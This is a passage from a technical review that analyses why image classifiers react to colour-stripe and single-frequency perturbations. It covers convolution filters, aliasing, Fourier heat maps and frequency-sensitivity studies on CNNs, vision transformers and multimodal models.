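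The factor of 224 is the same for every filter that responds to stripes at all, including one with random weights. So coherence, unlike the gain in the first layer, doesn't require oriented filters. But it requires later layers to combine responses from different rows with the same sign. Some units clearly do something like this. Olah and colleagues found that about a quarter of the units in InceptionV1's third convolutional layer could be described as line detectors, which respond more strongly to a single longer line than to a Gabor pattern. Many networks, including ResNet-50, also end by averaging each feature over the whole remaining grid. But this also averages across columns, where the stripes are as random as the noise and cancel in the same way.

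The two effects are the same effect on different scales. A stack of linear layers acts like one large filter, and its gain is at most the height of that filter. The formula also applies to the gradient of the margin, which acts as a filter as tall as the image. For a small perturbation, the variance of the change in the margin is ε² times the sum of the squared gradient values under noise, and ε² times the sum of the squared column totals of the gradient under stripes. Anyone with access to a network's weights could compute the ratio of the stripe variance to the noise variance for a set of photographs, and it could be anywhere from 0 to 224 for images 224 pixels tall.

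The calculation gives the size of the change but not its direction. Flipping the sign of every value in the stripes gives an equally likely pattern, so in a linear model stripes raise a rival class's score relative to the correct one as often as they lower it. But an ImageNet classifier has 999 rival classes, and a large random disturbance could lift any one of them above the correct class.

### Why single waves are the most sensitive directions

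Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, prove a more general result about convolution. They build on Goodfellow and others' idea that neural networks behave almost linearly, so small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. They ask which perturbation with a given l2 norm most changes the output of a linear convolutional network.

The answer follows from what a filter does to a wave. As the filter slides along, its output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the wave. Adding shifted copies of a wave with one frequency gives another wave with the same frequency, only with a different strength and shift. For the vertical Sobel filter, a wave with vertical frequency $\alpha$ and horizontal frequency $\beta$, both in cycles per pixel, comes out multiplied in strength by

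$$|2+2\cos 2\pi\alpha|\;\times\;|2\sin 2\pi\beta|.$$

The filter's response is largest, at 8, for an upright wave with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.25$. It is zero at $\beta=0.5$, where the wave becomes one-pixel stripes that alternate in sign, the finest vertical pattern possible. The filter subtracts columns that are two pixels apart, and in this pattern those columns are identical.

The colour stripes fall between these extremes because they spread their energy evenly over all horizontal frequencies. Averaging the filter's squared strength over those frequencies gives 32, which matches the result from the column sums. Averaging it over all possible waves, as for independent pixel noise, gives 12. For the same l2 norm, the best single wave gives 64. Regular stripes that alternate two columns up and two columns down also give 64 and stay within the same l-infinity limit. The random colour stripes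 are therefore a fairly good pattern for this filter, but far from the best.

A network has many filters and channels, but the argument remains much the same. At each frequency, a convolutional layer takes the strengths of that wave in its input channels and multiplies them by a small matrix to produce the strengths in its output channels. Different frequencies never mix. In a stack of layers with stride 1, the matrices for each frequency simply multiply together, giving a combined matrix $G(u,v)$. If $a(u,v)$ lists the strengths and shifts of the wave $(u,v)$ in each channel of the perturbation, the squared l2 norm of the output is, up to a constant factor,

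$$\sum_{u,v}\|G(u,v)\,a(u,v)\|^2 .$$

Some frequency is amplified the most, so moving all the perturbation's energy to that frequency, with the best mixture of colours, cannot reduce the output. The main result of Tsuzuku and Sato's propositions 1 and 2 is that, for linear convolutions with stride 1 and wrap-around padding, the most sensitive directions can always be chosen as single Fourier waves.

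Two other propositions extend this to skip connections and normalisation, which are common in modern networks. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and the input wave already has the right frequency. After training, normalisation only rescales each channel, so it becomes part of the convolution. The waves in the proof are complex-valued, but images contain only real numbers. Another proposition handles this by adding each wave to its mirror image, which has the opposite frequency, to give an ordinary cosine.

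None of these results shows that networks are especially sensitive to colour stripes. A network could be most sensitive to a slanted or horizontal wave, which vertical stripes don't contain. All of the stripes' energy is in upright waves, so they work well only against a network that amplifies those waves.

Stripes don't need to be at the exact frequency that produces the strongest response, because small filters cannot separate frequencies that are close together. Tsuzuku and Sato showed this by training layers of 3 by 3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave. The trained layers also responded strongly to waves with similar frequencies. Stripes with random signs can therefore activate many filters without being tuned to any of them.

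The propositions also concern how much the network's internal values change, which isn't the same as whether its prediction changes. The authors accept that the linear approximation may fail in deep networks. They tested the idea on trained networks, where suitably chosen single waves usually changed many more predictions than random noise did.

### How strides create aliasing

Strides complicate this picture because they make some frequencies indistinguishable from one another. A stride-2 convolution gives the same result as a stride-1 convolution followed by discarding every second row and column of the output. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) credits Zhang with describing max-pooling similarly, as taking the maximum at every position and then discarding some of the results.

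Consider an upright wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel. If only columns 0, 2, 4 and so on remain, its value at the $m$-th remaining column is

$$\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.4\cdot 2m)=\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.8\,m)=\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.2\,m)=\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.1\cdot 2m).$$

A wave of 0.1 cycles per pixel would give the last expression at the same columns. The fine wave, which repeats every 2.5 pixels, now looks the same as a broad one that repeats every 10, an effect called aliasing. In general, stride 2 makes a frequency $f$ between 0.25 and 0.5 look like $0.5-f$. Stripes that alternate at every pixel have a frequency of 0.5 and become a uniform shift, because the remaining columns all have the same sign.

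Signal processing usually prevents aliasing by first blurring the image to remove frequencies above 0.25 cycles per pixel. A network's filters could do this, but they don't have to. The vertical Sobel filter amplifies waves of 0.4 and 0.1 cycles per pixel equally, by a factor of about 4.7, and with a stride of 2 its outputs for the two differ only by a shift of half a cycle. A filter whose columns are −1, 2 and −1 responds strongly to strictly alternating stripes, and with a stride of 2 its output for them is the same everywhere.

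With stride 2 in both directions, four frequencies of the original grid combine into each frequency of the smaller one. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give the general rule. If $F(u,v)$ records the strength and shift of the wave $(u,v)$ on an $N$ by $N$ grid, then keeping only every $r$-th row and column leaves

$$F_r(u,v)=\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{p=0}^{r-1}\sum_{q=0}^{r-1}F\!\left(u+\frac{pN}{r},\;v+\frac{qN}{r}\right).$$

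The $r^2$ waves in the sum are the ones that look the same on the smaller grid. This agrees with Tsuzuku and Sato's proposition for larger strides, where the most sensitive directions are no longer single waves but can be chosen as mixtures of waves that alias together. If a layer only discarded pixels, for example, the best perturbation would be an equal mixture of four waves that changes only the quarter of the pixels that remain. A single wave would do worse because some of its energy would go into the discarded pixels.

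Aliasing can move fine stripes to low frequencies, where photographs have most of their power, but it does not explain why stripes would affect a network more than noise does. Dropping every second column of random stripes leaves random stripes of the same strength, and independent noise also stays independent when pixels are dropped. If anything, dropping rows reduces the stripes' advantage from coherence, because fewer rows are left to average. A network that only discarded rows until 7 were left would retain a factor of 7 instead of 224.

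Ribeiro and Schön measured aliasing at seven points where a trained 34-layer ResNet reduces the size of its grids. They counted a frequency as aliased if waves from outside the new, narrower range contributed significantly to it. On ImageNet photographs, roughly half of the components were aliased, usually with several frequencies mixed together. The network had evidently not learned to blur away everything that could alias.

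A network may still be able to tell the frequencies apart. In a simpler test, ResNets sorted noisy wave patterns into 400 classes by frequency, and one reached 99.2 per cent accuracy even though more than half of the components inside it were aliased. Adding channels could improve performance, but adding layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the network can use several channels to recover information that aliasing has hidden in one of them.

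They also attacked the ImageNet network with 100 steps of PGD. The share of aliased components rose only slightly, which they take as a sign that aliasing isn't the main weakness the attack exploits. This is reasonable evidence that attacks don't work by causing much more aliasing. It is weaker evidence against the idea that attacks exploit existing aliasing, because a perturbation could pass through the aliased components without increasing their number. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) takes the opposite view, and networks built to avoid aliasing offer a more direct test.

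### Nonlinear steps and image borders

The propositions are exact only up to the first nonlinear step. Setting negative values to zero turns a pure wave into a mixture of a constant, the original wave and waves at several multiples of its frequency. Frequencies that a linear network would keep separate can then affect each other, and the effect of a perturbation depends on the photograph.

Setting negative responses to zero before averaging could weaken the coherence effect considerably. On a uniform background, noise produces positive and negative responses about equally often, and averaging cancels them. Without the negative values, the average no longer shrinks towards zero. If the responses follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, it settles at about 0.4 times their typical size for both stripes and noise. Stripes then keep only the factor of 1.6 from the vertical Sobel filter in this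 average and lose the factor of 15 from coherence. The linear result holds better where the photograph already produces a strong positive response, because a small perturbation then rarely pushes it below zero.

A network can also keep both halves of the signal. Olah and colleagues note that Gabor filters almost always come in pairs in which one filter's weights are the negative of the other's, so each filter keeps the responses that the other loses. Some units in the next layer add such pairs together and respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Vertical stripes of either sign would activate such a unit if its filters were close to vertical.

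Tsuzuku and Sato don't cover max-pooling, which is also nonlinear, in their propositions. They suggest that it mixes the waves and that this made two of their networks less sensitive than the others. This seems doubtful as a general rule, because VGG-16 has five max-pooling layers and stripes still fooled it more easily than the other networks in the Square Attack tests.

A simple calculation suggests that max-pooling might favour stripes. Suppose a layer takes the maximum over each 2 by 2 block of a pattern whose values are all +ε or −ε. For noise, the maximum is +ε unless all four values are negative, so 15 blocks in 16 give +ε and the variance falls to 0.23ε². For stripes, each block has only two independent values, so the variance falls only to 0.75ε². Pooling therefore turns noise into an almost uniform shift but keeps most of the variation in stripes. This calculation again assumes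 a uniform background, and it applies pooling directly to the pattern instead of to filter responses.

The stripes' regularity along each column persists through more of the network than the wave argument covers. If the background is uniform and the padding wraps around, every row of the striped image is identical. Filtering, setting negative values to zero and max-pooling all treat every row the same way, so every grid in the network is also constant from top to bottom. On a real photograph this is only approximately true, and less so the more the photograph affects which values become zero.

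Zero padding breaks the stripe pattern at the edges. Gavrikov and Keuper note in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* that most image classifiers since AlexNet surround each grid with zeros instead of wrapping it around. Filters near the top and bottom then cover both stripes and zeros, so their responses differ from those in the middle. This affects only a few rows in the first layer, but on a 7 by 7 grid near the end of a network, 24 of the 49 positions lie on the border.

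Borders do affect attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of padding and found unusual concentrations or gaps in successful perturbations near the image edges. With 3 by 3 filters and standard training, networks with wrap-around padding, the kind in the propositions, classified 90.1 per cent of ordinary images correctly, against 90.3 per cent for zero padding. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 4.7 and 8.5 per cent. Wrap-around padding therefore looks like a fairly harmless simplification compared with leaving out the nonlinear steps, although these tests didn't include stripes or single waves.

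### Evidence for this explanation

The explanation is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it directly on the colour stripes. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (2022) comes closest. It compared noise that gives each changed value its own random sign with noise that gives a whole row one sign, at a maximum change of 16 steps out of 255. The row version amounts to horizontal black-and-white stripes on a random set of rows. The paper concludes that random noise, too, is more effective when it is uniform within regions.

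That supports the general idea that order makes a random pattern more effective, and the comparison involved no optimisation that could have favoured one of the patterns. But the stripes were horizontal and had no colour, and the attack's success doesn't show whether the gain came from the first-layer filters or from later layers combining responses along each row.

One could separate these explanations by cutting each vertical stripe into segments and giving each segment a random sign. Segments one pixel tall give independent pixel noise, segments 224 pixels tall give the full stripes, and the l-infinity and l2 norms are the same at every height. If the error rate stopped rising once the segments were somewhat taller than the first-layer filters, those filters would probably account for most of the effect. If it kept rising well beyond that height, coherence would be the better explanation.

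## Which frequencies do trained networks react to most?

A linear convolutional network reacts most strongly to a single wave, and its weights determine which one. Researchers test trained networks by adding waves to photographs one at a time and counting the networks' mistakes. Two such studies seem to disagree, but much of the disagreement comes from the range of frequencies that each displayed. Yin and colleagues found that networks with standard training make many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet networks are relatively robust to high frequencies and more sensitive to low and middle ones.

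### How to make a Fourier heat map

Each cell $(u,v)$ of a Fourier heat map stands for one wave, with $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ from left to right. In one colour channel of an image $N$ pixels high and wide, this wave is

$$W_{u,v}(i,j)=\frac{\sqrt{2}}{N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(ui+vj)}{N}+\varphi\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is a fixed shift and the factor in front gives almost every wave an l2 norm of exactly 1. To fill the cell, one multiplies the wave by a chosen strength $m$ and adds it to each channel $x_c$ of a test image with a random sign $r_c$:

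$$\tilde{x}_c = x_c + r_c\, m\, W_{u,v}.$$

The classifier then labels the perturbed image. One repeats this for many images, enters the share of wrong labels in that wave's cell, and moves on to the next wave. Yin and colleagues perturb the colour channels independently. If each channel gets its own sign, only a quarter of the perturbations are light and dark bands, and the rest are coloured.

In their maps, zero frequency is at the centre and the finest patterns are at the edges. The row through the centre holds all the upright waves, so only that row is relevant to vertical colour stripes. Horizontal stripes correspond to the column through the centre. Cells on opposite sides of the centre hold the same wave, so the map is symmetric and only half of it needs to be computed.

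Making these maps still takes a lot of computation. A CIFAR-10 map has 514 different waves, but a full map for 224 by 224 images has 25,090. Testing each of those on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 1.25 billion classifications. Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet map uses the whole validation set but covers only the central 63 by 63 cells, which takes about 100 million classifications.

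The choice of $m$ also affects the map. If the waves are very weak, every cell shows the network's ordinary error rate. If they are very strong, the network fails at almost every frequency, which hides the differences between them. A heat map therefore describes a network's sensitivity at only one strength.

### Standard training, noise and adversarial training

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a Wide ResNet, 1,000 test images and a norm of 4. The network with standard training was highly sensitive to every wave outside a small area at the centre of the map. Two other versions, one with adversarial training and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, were much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust than the standard network at the very lowest frequencies.

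The ImageNet map, for a ResNet-50 with a norm of 15.7, looked similar. Gaussian-noise training again reduced the error at the higher frequencies shown and raised it at the lowest. This comparison did not include adversarial training, so only the CIFAR-10 maps show its effect. The network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, had the largest area of low error around the centre, so it was relatively robust to both low and middle frequencies.

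At a norm of 15.7, some of these waves can cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76 per cent to less than 30 per cent. At a norm of 24, some bring it below 10 per cent, although a person can still tell what the picture shows.

A heat map tests only one wave at a time, so Yin and colleagues also added random noise from whole bands of frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, always with a norm of 8. When the noise came only from the nine lowest-frequency cells, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better. The trade-off between low and high frequencies therefore also appears when the noise mixes many waves.

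### The single Fourier attack

Tsuzuku and Sato turned the same idea into an attack that uses one wave as a universal perturbation. For each frequency, the attack adds the wave to a batch of images and records the fool ratio, the share of predictions that change. It then adds the wave with the highest ratio to every image. The search requires only the predicted classes and covers just two whole numbers, the wave's vertical and horizontal frequencies. The attack adds the same wave to all three colour channels, which produces light and dark bands without the colours in Yin and colleagues' version.

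At a maximum change of 10/255, the attack changed far more predictions on small photographs than random noise did. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the best wave changed between 72.3 and 95.8 per cent of predictions, depending on the network, while random noise changed between 13.0 and 26.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the best wave changed between 50.7 and 82.3 per cent, and noise changed between 5.0 and 8.1 per cent.

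On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the attack had little effect on three of the four networks. Even a wave three times as strong changed at most 0.4 per cent of their predictions. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that the uniform format of these images makes it easier for a network to pick out the true signal.

For ImageNet, they chose one wave and used it against four different networks. The table gives the fool ratios in per cent. It also includes a "signed" wave, with every value set to plus or minus the full budget, and, for each network, the best ready-made universal perturbation from an earlier method.

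| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| One wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| One wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| Signed wave, 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Signed wave, 20/255 | 74.1 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| Earlier universal perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

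The wave and the noise have the same l-infinity limit but different l2 norms. If the noise is uniform within the limit, its typical value is 0.58 times the maximum, compared with 0.71 for the wave. This gives the wave an advantage, but one far too small to explain the result. The wave at 10/255 has a smaller l2 norm than the noise at 20/255, yet it changed more than twice as many predictions.

The wave has another advantage, because the attack picked it as the best of thousands, while the noise is a random draw. The table shows that these networks are very sensitive to some waves, but not that a typical wave does more damage than noise.

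Of these patterns, the signed wave is the most similar to the colour stripes. It consists of regular light and dark stripes, not necessarily vertical, and has the same norms as colour stripes at the same budget. At a budget of 10/255, a little below the Square Attack's usual 0.05, it changed 40 per cent of ResNet-50's predictions without searching on each image. Random colour stripes of that strength would probably do less well, because nobody has chosen their frequency to suit the networks.

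Tsuzuku and Sato also tried changing a single pixel to its maximum value, which almost never fooled the networks. This is a reasonable comparison on CIFAR images, because a full-range change to one pixel has an l2 norm of at most 1 per channel and the wave has a norm of about 0.9. On ImageNet, the wave's norm is about 12, so the single-pixel change is too small for a fair comparison.

### Do the two studies conflict?

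Yin and colleagues state their budgets in the l2 norm, and Tsuzuku and Sato in the l-infinity norm. For comparison, the table converts both to the typical (root-mean-square) and largest change in a pixel value, in steps on the 0–255 scale. The conversion assumes that Yin and colleagues' norm applies to each channel separately, as their recipe implies. If the norm covered all three channels together, their values would be smaller by a factor of 1.7.

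| Perturbation | Stated budget | Typical change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 map | l2 norm 4 | 32 | 45 |
| Yin and colleagues, main ImageNet map | l2 norm 15.7 | 18 | 25 |
| Yin and colleagues, full ImageNet map | l2 norm 40 | 46 | 64 |
| Tsuzuku and Sato, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 maps | 10/255 | 7 | 10 |
| Tsuzuku and Sato, ImageNet map | 20/255 | 14 | 20 |
| Colour stripes in the Square Attack | 0.05 | 13 | 13 |

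On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues' waves were 4.5 times as strong, which may explain part of the large area of high error in their map. The two ImageNet maps used waves of similar strength, 18 and 14 steps, so strength is unlikely to explain why one study found high sensitivity at "all but the lowest" frequencies and the other found relative robustness at high ones.

A better explanation is that the maps cover different ranges. The ImageNet map shows only the central 63 by 63 cells of the spectrum, which reach 31 cycles per image in either direction, or 0.14 cycles per pixel out of a maximum of 0.5. "All but the lowest frequencies" therefore means frequencies from just outside the centre up to about 0.14 cycles per pixel. Tsuzuku and Sato's map covers the whole spectrum. Both findings hold if the error is low at the lowest frequencies, rises quickly as frequency increases, and falls again at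 the highest.

Yin and colleagues map the full spectrum in their appendix, at the much higher norm of 40. They describe an error of at least 95 per cent in a large area around the centre. That wording suggests a lower error further out, which would agree with Tsuzuku and Sato. But waves of this strength change pixel values by up to 64 steps, so the result may not carry over to weak perturbations.

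Tsuzuku and Sato put the highest frequencies at the centre of their maps, so the two sets of maps are easy to misread when compared by eye. Their maps are also less precise, because each cell comes from a single batch of images. Their waves have no colour, so it remains possible that ImageNet networks tolerate fine patterns in brightness better than fine patterns in colour.

The main ImageNet map has a serious gap for the colour stripes, because it covers only 63 of their 224 horizontal frequencies, which hold 28 per cent of their energy. The stripes' individual waves are also weaker than those in the map. At ε = 0.05, each frequency in the stripes, together with its mirror image, has an expected norm of about 1.06 per channel, about a fifteenth of the norm in the map. Heat maps can suggest which parts of the stripes matter, but one can't add up their cells to predict the effect of the whole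 pattern.

### Measuring sensitivity with the gradient

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, avoid large perturbations by using the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Like the margin, the loss changes under a small perturbation in proportion to the perturbation's inner product with the gradient. The Fourier transform of the gradient gives this inner product for every wave at once, so one gradient calculation per image replaces thousands of separate tests.

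They average the gradient over the three colour channels, take its Fourier transform $F$, and group the waves into rings by their distance $k$ from zero frequency, measured in cycles per image. The sensitivity of ring $k$ is its share of the total power:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2},$$

where $r(u,v)$ is the distance of the wave from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. The final profile is the average over 1,000 validation images.

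ImageNet networks with standard training were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Krishnamachari and colleagues divide the spectrum, which ends at 0.5 cycles per pixel, into equal thirds, so the middle third runs from about 0.17 to 0.33. Most popular convolutional networks had similar profiles. One exception was Inception v3, which was more sensitive to low frequencies. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset tested. Those datasets included ImageNet, so the result fills a gap in Yin and colleagues' maps.

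The profile adds up the power of all the waves in a ring, and outer rings contain more waves. A ring at 80 cycles has about four times as many as one at 20, so if both have the same total power, the average wave at 20 cycles has about four times the power of the average wave at 80. The profile can therefore peak in the middle even if the most damaging single waves in the heat map are at lower frequencies. Accounting for the number of waves also brings the ImageNet result closer to that of Tsuzuku and Sato.

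The measure shows how a network's sensitivity is divided among frequencies but not how large it is overall, so a robust network and a fragile one can have the same profile. Averaging the channels also removes any part of the gradient that raises one colour and lowers another by the same amount, and two thirds of the energy in the colour stripes is in such differences between channels.

### What the profiles imply for the stripes

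A short calculation connects these profiles to the comparison between stripes and independent pixel noise. Suppose that all of a network's sensitivity is at a distance of $f$ cycles per pixel from zero frequency, spread evenly over all directions. For a 224 by 224 image, that ring contains about $2\pi f\times 224$ waves, and only two of them are upright. The stripes give each upright wave 224 times the power it has in the noise, and give the other waves none. For a small perturbation, the expected squared change in the margin under stripes, divided by that under noise, is therefore

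$$224\times\frac{2}{2\pi f\times 224}=\frac{1}{\pi f}.$$

This ratio is 3.2 at 0.1 cycles per pixel, 1.6 at 0.2, 1 at about 0.32 and 0.8 at 0.4. So stripes should affect a network more than noise does if the network is mostly sensitive to frequencies below 0.32 cycles per pixel, and less if it is mostly sensitive to higher ones.

This reverses the usual account of the stripes. They may work well on ImageNet networks because those networks react more to low and middle frequencies than to the finest detail, and the stripes have a smaller share of their energy in the finest detail than noise does.

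The estimate assumes that all directions are equal. On ResNet-50, vertical stripes were a better starting pattern for the Square Attack than horizontal ones, which the calculation can't explain. A network that responds unusually strongly to upright waves could react more to vertical stripes at any frequency.

### Differences between datasets

The ImageNet findings don't hold for every set of images. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Both contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. They made heat maps using noise with a norm of 4, as Yin and colleagues had, and 1,000 images that each network classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low-frequency and high-frequency noise, while the SVHN network was sensitive to low-frequency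 but not high-frequency noise.

The two networks also had different designs, a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a VGG-like network for SVHN, so this test alone can't separate the effect of the images from that of the network. Krishnamachari and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for both datasets and found the same contrast. Its gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on SVHN. When they added single waves to the images, the CIFAR-10 network made most errors at medium to high frequencies and the SVHN network at low to medium ones. Because the two methods agree, the difference between the datasets is probably real.

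Both papers also measured reliance by removing frequencies from test images without retraining the network. Bernhard and colleagues found that the SVHN network coped better than the CIFAR-10 network when only low frequencies remained, and worse when only high frequencies remained. In these cases, the networks' reliance on frequencies was consistent with their sensitivity to them.

Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all spatial frequencies above a set limit from images in CIFAR-10 and in 25 ImageNet classes. With a limit of 0.16 cycles per pixel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9 to 18.6 per cent. With nearly the same limit, accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell only from 84.6 to 77.2 per cent, so that network evidently made some use of finer detail but could do fairly well without it. Its accuracy fell to 54.2 per cent when the limit was 0.09.

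Image size accounts for some of this gap. On a CIFAR-10 image, 0.16 cycles per pixel is only 5 cycles across, and removing everything finer blurs the object's outline. On a 224-pixel image, the limit leaves 37 cycles. A "high" frequency in a small image can therefore carry shape information that a larger image carries at low frequencies. But size can't be the whole explanation, since SVHN images are as small as CIFAR-10 images.

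CIFAR-10 results are therefore a poor guide to how ImageNet networks react to colour stripes. The Square Attack's tests of different starting patterns used ImageNet, where networks appear less sensitive to the finest patterns.

### Ordered noise with many frequencies

Networks also react strongly to patterns less regular than single waves. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) borrowed two kinds of noise that artists use to generate textures in computer graphics. Both are random but much more ordered than noise drawn independently for each pixel.

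To make Perlin noise, a program assigns a random direction to each point of a coarse grid and blends smoothly between the points. It can then add finer copies of the result. Co and colleagues pass the values through a sine function, which turns the smooth hills and valleys into winding bands. They also use Gabor noise, which consists of many small patches of waves. In their version, all patches in a pattern have the same size and wavelength. For example, when a patch holds several cycles of 20 pixels each, most of its energy lies near 0.05 cycles per pixel.

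Co and colleagues tested five networks, one of which had a form of adversarial training, on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For comparison, they also tested independent pixel noise at the full budget. Randomly chosen procedural patterns fooled the networks on more than half of the images on average, far more than the noise did. The best single patterns fooled a network on up to 90 per cent of the images.

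The average for random patterns is the more informative result because these patterns did well without any search, while the winning wave in the single Fourier attack was chosen from thousands. This suggests that the networks are sensitive to banded textures of many widths and directions.

Co and colleagues' results are less informative about frequency. They call a pattern "high-frequency" when its edges are close together in the image, which they note differs from spectral frequency. Broad bands with sharp borders have many high-frequency components, but most of their energy is at lower frequencies. Placing the successful patterns on a frequency heat map would require computing their spectra.

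### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers. They cut an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and combine information across patches using a mechanism called self-attention. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that self-attention acts as a low-pass operator, weakening higher frequencies increasingly with depth. This suggests that these models might ignore fine patterns.

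In gradient measurements on ImageNet by Krishnamachari and colleagues, the vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while several of the convolutional networks became less sensitive towards the high end of the range.

The two findings are compatible because self-attention responds only to differences between patches. A grid of 16-pixel patches can't represent more than one cycle every 32 pixels, or about 0.03 cycles per pixel. Finer waves reach the attention layers only through the step that turns each patch's pixels into a list of numbers. A wave that repeats every 4 pixels, for example, fits exactly four times into each patch, so it changes every patch in the same way. A low-pass operation across the patches would leave this uniform shift unchanged. The colour stripes could pass through in a similar way if a patch's numbers depend on the stripes' upright waves, but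 no one seems to have tested this on a transformer.

*FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a more recent heat map, made using 500 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The paper is about a faster way to train DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. The method uses low-resolution images for the first three quarters of training, then switches to full resolution and adds Gaussian noise to a random square in each image.

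Compared with ordinary DINOv2 training, the new method lowered the error at high and medium frequencies, and lowered it more around the centre of the map. It also raised the error somewhere in the "mid-to-high" range. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the individual bands, so it is hard to tell where the error stops falling and starts rising. The comparison shows that training can change a transformer's sensitivity at different frequencies, but not which frequencies transformers in general react to most.

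Their tests with corrupted images are easier to interpret. In one comparison that changed only the noisy squares, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 21.7 to 48.7 per cent. Accuracy in fog, a mostly low-frequency change, also rose slightly, from 38.4 to 40.2 per cent. In this model, noise training did not produce the loss of accuracy at low frequencies that Yin and colleagues found in convolutional networks. This may be because the noise covered only part of each image.

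### Multimodal models

Models that take both text and images allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask them about what an image shows. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* borrows its method from experiments on human vision. In each trial, a model receives a grey image with noise from one narrow band of frequencies and a question such as whether the image contains a pattern. The researchers used 160 levels of contrast and 25 wordings of the question, with 10 different noise images for each combination.

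For every frequency, they fitted the share of "yes" answers at contrast $c$ with the curve

$$P(c)=1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}.$$

The detection threshold is the contrast at which this reaches one half, or $\alpha(\ln 2)^{1/\beta}$, and sensitivity is one divided by the threshold. A model that outputs "yes" for even a faint pattern has high sensitivity at that pattern's frequency.

The eight open models in the main comparison, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, had very different curves. Some peaked clearly at intermediate frequencies, as the human curve does, while others were flat or rose or fell steadily. Even within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the correlation with the human curve was 0.86 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger one. The curves also changed considerably with the wording of the question, especially for the InternVL2.5 models, so they partly measure how a model handles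 language.

Results from two InternVL3 models are the most useful for comparison with heat maps. When the researchers added equally strong noise to photographs, one frequency band at a time, both models lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where they were best at detecting a pattern on a plain background. Removing a band also did the most harm at those frequencies, though less than adding noise did. These two models therefore again relied most on the frequencies they were most sensitive to. However, both had a clear peak in their detection curves, and the result might not hold for models with flat curves.

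In its filtering test, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) measured only vision-language models' reliance on different frequencies. It applied filters with different cutoffs and recorded the smallest cutoff at which the model's answer changed. Answers changed at smaller cutoffs when the filter removed high frequencies than when it removed low ones. The paper interprets this as sensitivity to the removal of high frequencies, but that is doubtful because a low-pass filter with a small cutoff removes almost everything, so a changed answer is unsurprising. The paper's other finding is more secure. Removing low frequencies changed answers over a wide range of cutoffs, and in both tests the model's margin shrank gradually before the answer changed, so the answers did not depend entirely on one frequency band.

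In these models, the text of the question could also affect which frequencies matter. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) studies this by comparing a perturbation's spectrum, band by band, with a profile of the model's attention. The method converts images to greyscale and combines all directions at the same frequency. That may be adequate for blur or compression, but it would discard the colours and upright direction of colour stripes, which are much of what distinguishes them from other patterns.

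## Does the sensitivity come from the training images or from the architecture?

The training images and the architecture both contribute. The images determine which frequencies carry information that a network can learn to use, and small convolutional filters make higher frequencies easier to pick up. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that change one and keep the other fixed. When researchers altered the training images but kept the same design, the networks became sensitive to different frequencies. Removing the convolutions while keeping the same images made networks respond less to fine detail.

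### Fine detail as a clue to the label

Training rewards a network for predicting the right label, whether or not a person could see the clue it used. If faint detail helps to predict the label, a network that uses it will make fewer mistakes, but small changes to that detail may cause it to misclassify an image. Yin and colleagues describe an extreme case from earlier research, a version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel reveals the digit. A network can do very well on these images by using only that pixel, but it then does badly on images without it.

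Photographs seem to contain similar but less obvious clues. For example, Yin and colleagues' networks reached about 50 per cent accuracy on ImageNet using filtered images in which the remaining detail was nearly invisible.

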